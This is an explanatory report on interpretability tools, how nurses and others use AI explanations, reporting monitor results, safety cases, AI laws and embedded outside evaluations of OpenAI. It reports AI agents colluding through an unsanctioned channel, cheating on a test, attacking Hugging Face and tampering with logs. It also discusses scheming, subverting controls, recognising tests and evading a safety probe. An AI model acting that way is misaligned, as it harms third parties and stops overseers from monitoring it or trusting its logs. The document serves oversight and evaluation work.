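In another incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company. They focused on 7–13 July, and their scope excluded earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation.

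Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. The cheating grew into an attack that 700 agents joined. Agents also tried to tamper with logs. This account is based on the agents' transcripts and messages.

This evidence was enough to establish that the agents had cooperated and how the attack had begun, because they had written to each other about it. Activations might have helped to explain whether the agents regarded Hugging Face as a legitimate target, but OpenAI would have had reason to stop them and separate them properly either way. Investigators using internals would also still need reliable logs, because recomputing activations from an altered transcript produces the activations for the altered text.

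### Selective publication

Apart from the OpenAI investigation, nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the tools, ran the audits and decided what to publish. Readers can reasonably suspect that the published cases are the ones in which the tools worked. Suppose a laboratory applied an NLA to 40 strange behaviours and got a useful explanation for three. If it published only those three, readers would greatly overestimate how often the method helps, even if each published case was accurate.

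In its defence, Anthropic has published results unfavourable to its methods. It described the internal evidence from the incidents as weak, withdrew its first explanation, and reported that most benchmark runs with an NLA failed. It released the full Mythos 5 transcript, NLA training code, and trained NLAs for open models, so outsiders can repeat some of the work. Anthropic also doesn't control every disclosure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had already reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

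These points make deliberate cherry-picking less likely, but we still don't know how many times auditors used internals and learned nothing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* recommends independent validation before auditors treat even a recurring theme in NLA descriptions as a finding, which would improve individual cases but not reveal the unreported ones. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents may help more, because it allows access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. To judge how useful the tools are, METR would also need the NLA readings that produced nothing useful.

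## Explaining outputs to the people who act on them

Auditors can spend days investigating a model, but a nurse at the help line has about a minute to decide whether to send, correct or block a held reply. Suppose the reply warns that two common drugs are dangerous together. The system could tell the nurse that the probe at layer 76 scored six tokens above 0.9. That correctly explains why the system held the reply, but the nurse needs to know whether the drugs are actually dangerous together.

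### What the nurse needs

The nurse would get more use from seeing the suspect sentence, the drug database's entry for the two drugs, and how often similar flags have been right. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) similarly argue that AI systems across medicine should give clinicians relevant reference cases and information about reliability.

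*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of an AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These correlations are weak (0.26 for explanations), and people who already trusted the AI may have been more willing to use its explanations.

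Nurses may also reject a faithful explanation because it doesn't match what they already know. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which laypeople trusted explanations that accurately represented the model, while experts trusted explanations that matched their existing knowledge. A nurse might dismiss a correct flag because the stated reason is an odd brand name, and accept a false alarm because the reason mentions liver damage.

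### What practitioners report

Early studies of interpretability in companies mostly involved the people who build models. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, 17 of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers, from 20 companies. They distinguished model builders, "model breakers" who check the model, and consumers who use its output. Their interviewees used interpretability to build trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model. An explanation can therefore persuade a manager to approve a release without helping the people who use the model's output, such as nurses.

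Specialists also misread these tools. Hong and colleagues cite *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) describes a study of 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly the same difficulties formulating the problem, investigating it with colleagues, and working across teams that had no standard practices. A follow-up with seven practitioners concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular on-the-job training. If so, the help line can't expect a nurse to interpret a SHAP chart after a short introduction.

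A review from August 2026 suggests that many of these difficulties remain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 161 studies of practitioners, the latest from August 2025, on subjects including fairness, privacy, safety and interpretability. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, the work had become more routine, and more companies used toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lacked training and consistent support from their organisations, and the tools often didn't fit their products. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so this literature is much better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what would help them.

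### The average effect of explanations

Experiments with users can test whether explanations improve decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 such studies. Participants made choices that were right or wrong, and the explanations were lists of influential inputs, counterfactuals or similar examples. Haag measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores.

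People who had an AI with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who had an AI without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains are about 5 points and 1 point. The smaller effect may be an overestimate, because it was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

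Results with clinicians also vary. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI tools sometimes improved decisions and sometimes didn't, often for unclear reasons.

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others.

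### How accuracy can hide lost corrections

Suppose an AI recommends whether each patient should see a doctor that day. It is right in 85 of 100 cases. A nurse deciding alone is right in 80% of cases, independently of whether the AI is right. If the nurse follows the AI 70% of the time and otherwise decides alone, accuracy is

0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 80% = 83.5%

Now suppose an explanation makes the advice more persuasive but doesn't help the nurse judge it, so the nurse follows the AI 90% of the time. Accuracy rises to 84.5%, but the nurse corrects only 1.2 of the AI's 15 errors (15 × 0.1 × 0.8), compared with 3.6 before (15 × 0.3 × 0.8).

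*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives names to the four possible outcomes. In the last column of the table, a better explanation leads the nurse to follow 90% of right advice but only 50% of wrong advice.

| Outcome per 100 cases | Follows 70% of advice | Follows 90% of advice | Follows 90% if right, 50% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence (AI right, nurse agrees) | 79.9 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
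| Detrimental override (AI right, nurse disagrees) | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Corrective override (AI wrong, nurse corrects it) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Detrimental adherence (AI wrong, nurse agrees) | 11.4 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% | 89.3% |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy because the nurse overrides correct advice less often, but more of the AI's errors reach patients. If each of those errors does twice as much harm as overriding correct advice, total harm goes up. As long as the nurse follows right and wrong advice equally often, the two together can't be more accurate than the AI alone, at 85%. To improve on that, an explanation has to help the nurse tell good advice from bad.

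### When the AI is wrong

In several experiments, explanations mainly persuaded people to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students diagnostic cases with advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but that equals the gain from right advice alone (0.734 × 4.3). Subtracting the loss from wrong advice (0.266 × 4.6) leaves about 1.9 points. When wrong advice came with an explanation, accuracy fell most among students who had been unsure of the diagnosis beforehand.

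In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also made people rely on the AI more. An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared laypeople with doctors. The 623 laypeople had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

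| Change in laypeople's accuracy | Prediction and confidence | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Overall | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation has the better overall figure only because the AI was usually right, and the overall differences between types of explanation were not significant. But the written explanation made wrong advice significantly more damaging. This is a reason for the help line to be careful about showing fluent explanations to patients, who usually can't check them.

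The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Medical students relied more on the AI in the same task, which supports that interpretation. But the doctors named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Wrong advice could lower accuracy more for a nurse who usually knows the right dose.

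### Reading explanations and deciding first

People often don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some also saw the AI's reasons as highlights, a bar chart or text. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this step. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown it didn't follow it. However, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and people generally spent about half as long on advice they already agreed with.

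When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text was the most persuasive format. Among people with no experience of AI, text explanations led 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the explanations barely helped them tell whether the AI was right. Participants' final accuracy was 72.3%, slightly below the AI's 73%.

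Evidence is mixed on whether making people decide before they see the advice helps them reject wrong advice. Xu and colleagues recommend it for clinicians, and an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that it helped. But in *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the odds of accepting wrong advice in the student task by about 58%. The effect may depend on the task, so the help line should test the order of its own screens.

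Asking nurses whether they trust the system also won't reliably show how often they agree with it. In the 2026 study, reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation.

### A test plan for the help line

The help line can compare four versions of the screen on which nurses review held replies.

| Group | What the nurse sees |
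|---|---|
| No AI | The patient's question and the reply |
| AI alone | The same, with one claim marked "probably invented" |
| AI with explanation | The same mark and a written reason |
| AI with confidence score | The same mark and the share of past flags with a similar score that were right |

If researchers compared the explanation only with no AI, they would mistake the benefit of the flag for a benefit of the explanation. The explanation also has to work better than the confidence score, which is a simpler alternative.

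Each nurse would review 60 replies that pharmacists have already checked. The flag should be right in 48 and a false alarm in 12, which is close to the 81% precision nurses would see at work. The nurses should be the help line's own staff, working under their usual time pressure, because online volunteers may respond differently.

The help line would measure accuracy, time per reply and the share of false alarms that nurses accept. It should also count how often they override correct flags, because a nurse who distrusts every flag would accept no false alarms. Time per reply matters because, with about 1,055 flags a day, an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read would use almost six hours of nurses' time each day.

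Accuracy alone is not sensitive enough for a test of this size. Each group would need about 21,000 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 83.5% to 84.5% in the example above, at the usual 5% significance level. In the same example, the share of wrong advice that nurses let stand rises from 76% to 92%. Detecting that rise would take only about 80 decisions on wrong advice per group, or seven nurses with 12 false alarms each. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same nurse tend to be alike and the effect may be smaller. Having every nurse try all four screens would require fewer people, but what they learned from one screen could affect how they used the next, which is why Haag excluded studies with that design.

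In this test, a nurse who relies on wrong advice blocks a good reply. If the help line also wanted the system to clear replies as safe, it would need a second test that included invented facts the system missed, because nurses who trusted the system too much would send those facts to patients.

A wrong explanation can also do harm when the flag is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations of correct advice impaired their later reasoning. A natural language autoencoder could produce these explanations, since it sometimes invents details. The help line could test for this harm by giving wrong reasons for some correct flags, asking the nurses about the same drugs a week later without AI, and then telling them which reasons were wrong.

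The confidence score is easier to maintain than the explanation, so the help line should keep the explanation only if it leads to better decisions than the score does, or to equally good decisions in less time. Patients may still have a legal right to an explanation, even if the nurse does better without one.

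## Reporting results so that outsiders can check them

A release board, auditor or regulator has to decide whether to rely on the help line's monitor without having built it. They can't see which tests the engineer ran but didn't report, and readers of Anthropic's audits have the same problem. The engineer can help by stating claims precisely enough that evidence could contradict them, and by explaining how others could look for that evidence.

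### A one-page report

The claim form the engineer filled in earlier covers the model, the component, the data, the error rates and the untested conditions. Outsiders also need to know who could repeat the work and what would make the help line withdraw the claim. Otherwise people can easily keep relying on a claim about one version of a model after that version has been replaced. The report for the improved probe and the database check fits on a page.

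| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe and the database check together hold back about 85% of replies that contain an invented medical fact |
| Decision served | Whether to release the current model with this monitor |
| Version | The exact weights, system prompt, chat template, serving software, probe and threshold |
| Evidence | Pharmacists read about 200,000 replies to real patients, none of them used in training the probe, and found 200 bad ones. The probe flagged 180, and the database check confirmed 171 of those |
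| Error rates | Catches 85.5% (95% interval 81% to 90%), so about 145 bad replies a day get through (roughly 95 to 195). Holds up about 200 good replies a day |
| Baseline | The database check alone, run on every reply, catches 95% but raises 20,930 flags a day, of which 4.5% are right |
| Untested conditions | Drugs approved since the sample; questions written to mislead the model; invented facts that the pharmacists overlooked |
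| Who could repeat it | Anyone with suitable chips, on made-up questions; only an auditor on the help line's premises, on patients' replies |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any change to an item under "version"; more than 1,300 or fewer than 800 flags a day after the second check, three days running; a new sample of 200 bad replies in which the two checks catch fewer than 80% |
| Responsible | The engineer who built the monitor, and a pharmacist who did not |

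The lower limit on flags is meant to catch a probe that has stopped working. The 80% limit allows for chance variation. If the two checks really catch 85.5% of bad replies, they would catch fewer than 80% in only about one in 100 samples of 200 bad replies.

An auditor should worry most about the evidence field, because the error rates depend on the pharmacists having noticed the bad replies. The auditor can test this by secretly adding 100 replies with known invented facts to those the pharmacists review. If the pharmacists notice 90 of them, they probably overlooked about 22 bad replies in the real sample. If the monitor missed all 22 as well, it caught 171 out of 222, or 77%. Rereading some of the replies the pharmacists passed is less informative. If the auditor rereads 300 and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the rest could still be bad, which would be about 2,000 replies, ten times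 as many as the pharmacists found.

The help line could also publish the probe, which is only 8,193 numbers (about 16 KB), since patients asking about ibuprofen have no reason to try to evade it. Publishing a monitor that looks for dangerous requests would be a mistake, because anyone with the model's weights could search for wordings that keep the score low.

### System cards and safety cases

Developers usually publish such results in a system card, and outside assessors contribute some of the evidence. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

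A system card can list evidence without arguing that it is sufficient. That argument belongs in a safety case. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports the definitions of "safety claim" and "safety case" that OpenAI published in September 2026. A safety claim is a specific, testable assertion that bears on a model's safety, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It must also state the assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk.

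The help line's safety case might include the claim that at most 200 bad replies a day get through. The upper end of the report's interval is about 195, so the evidence only just supports the claim. If the pharmacists overlooked 22 bad replies that the monitor also missed, about 255 a day would get through and the claim would be false. The safety case also needs claims that the report doesn't cover, such as that nurses deal correctly with the replies the monitor holds.

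How far a reviewer can rely on evidence from a model's internals depends on what the evidence is meant to show. The probe's error rates come from comparing its flags with pharmacists' judgements, so a reviewer can treat them like the error rates of any other test. Evidence about what a model represents or intends is weaker, because nobody has an independent answer to compare it with. A reviewer could remove every such finding and check whether the conclusion still follows. The case for releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have passed this check. A case that depends on finding no deception in a natural language autoencoder's descriptions would fail it, and shouldn't be the basis for a release.

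Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
4. Reasoning about subversion would be detected.

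All four claims have to hold. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Evidence from a model's internals bears most directly on the fourth claim, and also on the second when the model can recognise tests.

Outsiders can also review an argument without repeating the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to be dangerous, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations could have repeated that, so outside assessors examined the method and results instead. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, assessed OpenAI's evidence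 that a training mistake had not made its models' written reasoning harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company. Reviewers can find a bad inference this way, but they are unlikely to discover a transcript that the company left out.

### What the law requires

Some laws require an organisation to explain a decision to the person it affects. Others require a developer to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits the risks of its models. None of the laws below requires anyone to inspect a model's internals.

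| Provision | Applies | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | From 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | The provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its operator to interpret the output, and supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | From 2 August 2026 on paper | The operator must explain, to a person whom a decision harms, what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision |
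| GDPR, Article 22 | Since 25 May 2018 | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except under a contract, a law or explicit consent |
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
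| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |

The EU's high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 legislators agreed to postpone them. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect until December 2027. The list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients but not answering general medical questions. A help line that only answers questions could still fall under the rules for regulated products if its software counts as a medical device.

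Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would matter if the help line's system decided by itself which patients get a same-day appointment. Patients could then demand that a person intervene and could contest the decision. The law sets stricter conditions for decisions based on health data, usually explicit consent. Having a nurse make the final decision might not take it outside Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and the same reasoning may apply when a nurse follows the AI in 90% of cases.

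The duty to explain such decisions comes mainly from Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data in a form the person can understand, so providing a formula is not enough. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would presumably fail this test. This is a problem for anyone who wants a language model to make such decisions, because no current method reliably produces faithful explanations of its outputs.

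The American state laws target the companies that build the most powerful models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the threshold. The law would not cover the help line's model. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports the same revenue threshold for New York, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

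According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers. An auditor could ask for evidence from a model's internals, but could also rely entirely on documents, interviews and tests of behaviour. The EU comes closest to inspection, since Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. But the article doesn't oblige developers to study their own models' activations. Such a duty would be hard to enforce today because there is no agreed standard for which results would count as a pass.

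### Bank supervision

Banks have more experience than most organisations in justifying models to outsiders. Supervisors expect them to document each important model, have it validated by people who didn't build it, and monitor it in use. *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, points out that such rules often require explainability only implicitly, and that complex AI models may not be able to meet them. It also warns that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable.

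They suggest that supervisors could accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict their use to certain kinds of risk or set a floor under the result. If the standard formula requires €100 million and the model calculates €60 million, a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure would make the bank hold €72.5 million. Like the help line's drug database, the floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody can explain it.

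Some banks are also trying to look inside AI models. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Their earlier paper, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), applied mechanistic interpretability to sentiment analysis, trading strategies, bias and hallucination detection. Such a monitor is itself a model, so a bank that relied on one would have to validate it too.

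### Levels of outside access

What an outsider can verify depends on what the organisation lets them use.

| Access | What an assessor could do at the help line | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask test questions and count invented facts | Whether the model recognised the test |
| Activations through a controlled interface | Recalculate the probe's scores, train a rival probe, run permitted patching experiments | Whether the interface runs the same model as the service |
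| Weights | Repeat any experiment on the model, retrain it, search it for backdoors | Patients' replies, logs, how staff respond to flags |
| Work on site | Read logs and training records, interview staff | Whatever the terms exclude, possibly including activations |

A developer of closed models has good reason to prefer an interface that returns only the values an assessor requests, because nobody can take back leaked weights. The assessor can partly check the interface by sending the same prompts to the public service and comparing the answers. Since the help line's model is open-weight, an auditor could download it and recompute a sample of the activations.

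The timing of outside testing matters as well as its depth. Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is insufficient. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught the attack.

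### OpenAI's embedded assessments

After that attack, Anthropic said it would bring independent evaluators into the company. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | Subject | Selected terms |
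|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, using model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
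| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |

Only Goodfire's assignment centres on interpretability, and its main audience is inside OpenAI. Outsiders may therefore learn the least from it, even if it does the most to improve OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assignment looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

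The publication terms are looser than those of a year earlier. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the new terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

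Critics object mainly to the scope. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Von Arx argues that such conversations show assessors what they have missed. Apollo is also dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

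OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why employees need approval to talk to an assessor. Confidentiality explains that better, and it will still be a concern when standards exist.

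Assessors can at least tell readers what they were not allowed to see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report what access Transluce requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. These disclosures help readers judge an assessor's access, but readers will find it much harder to tell whether a finding changed a decision.

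The most serious restriction is on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but can't publish any results about it, even though some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will have to rely on the committee to act on the findings about these models.
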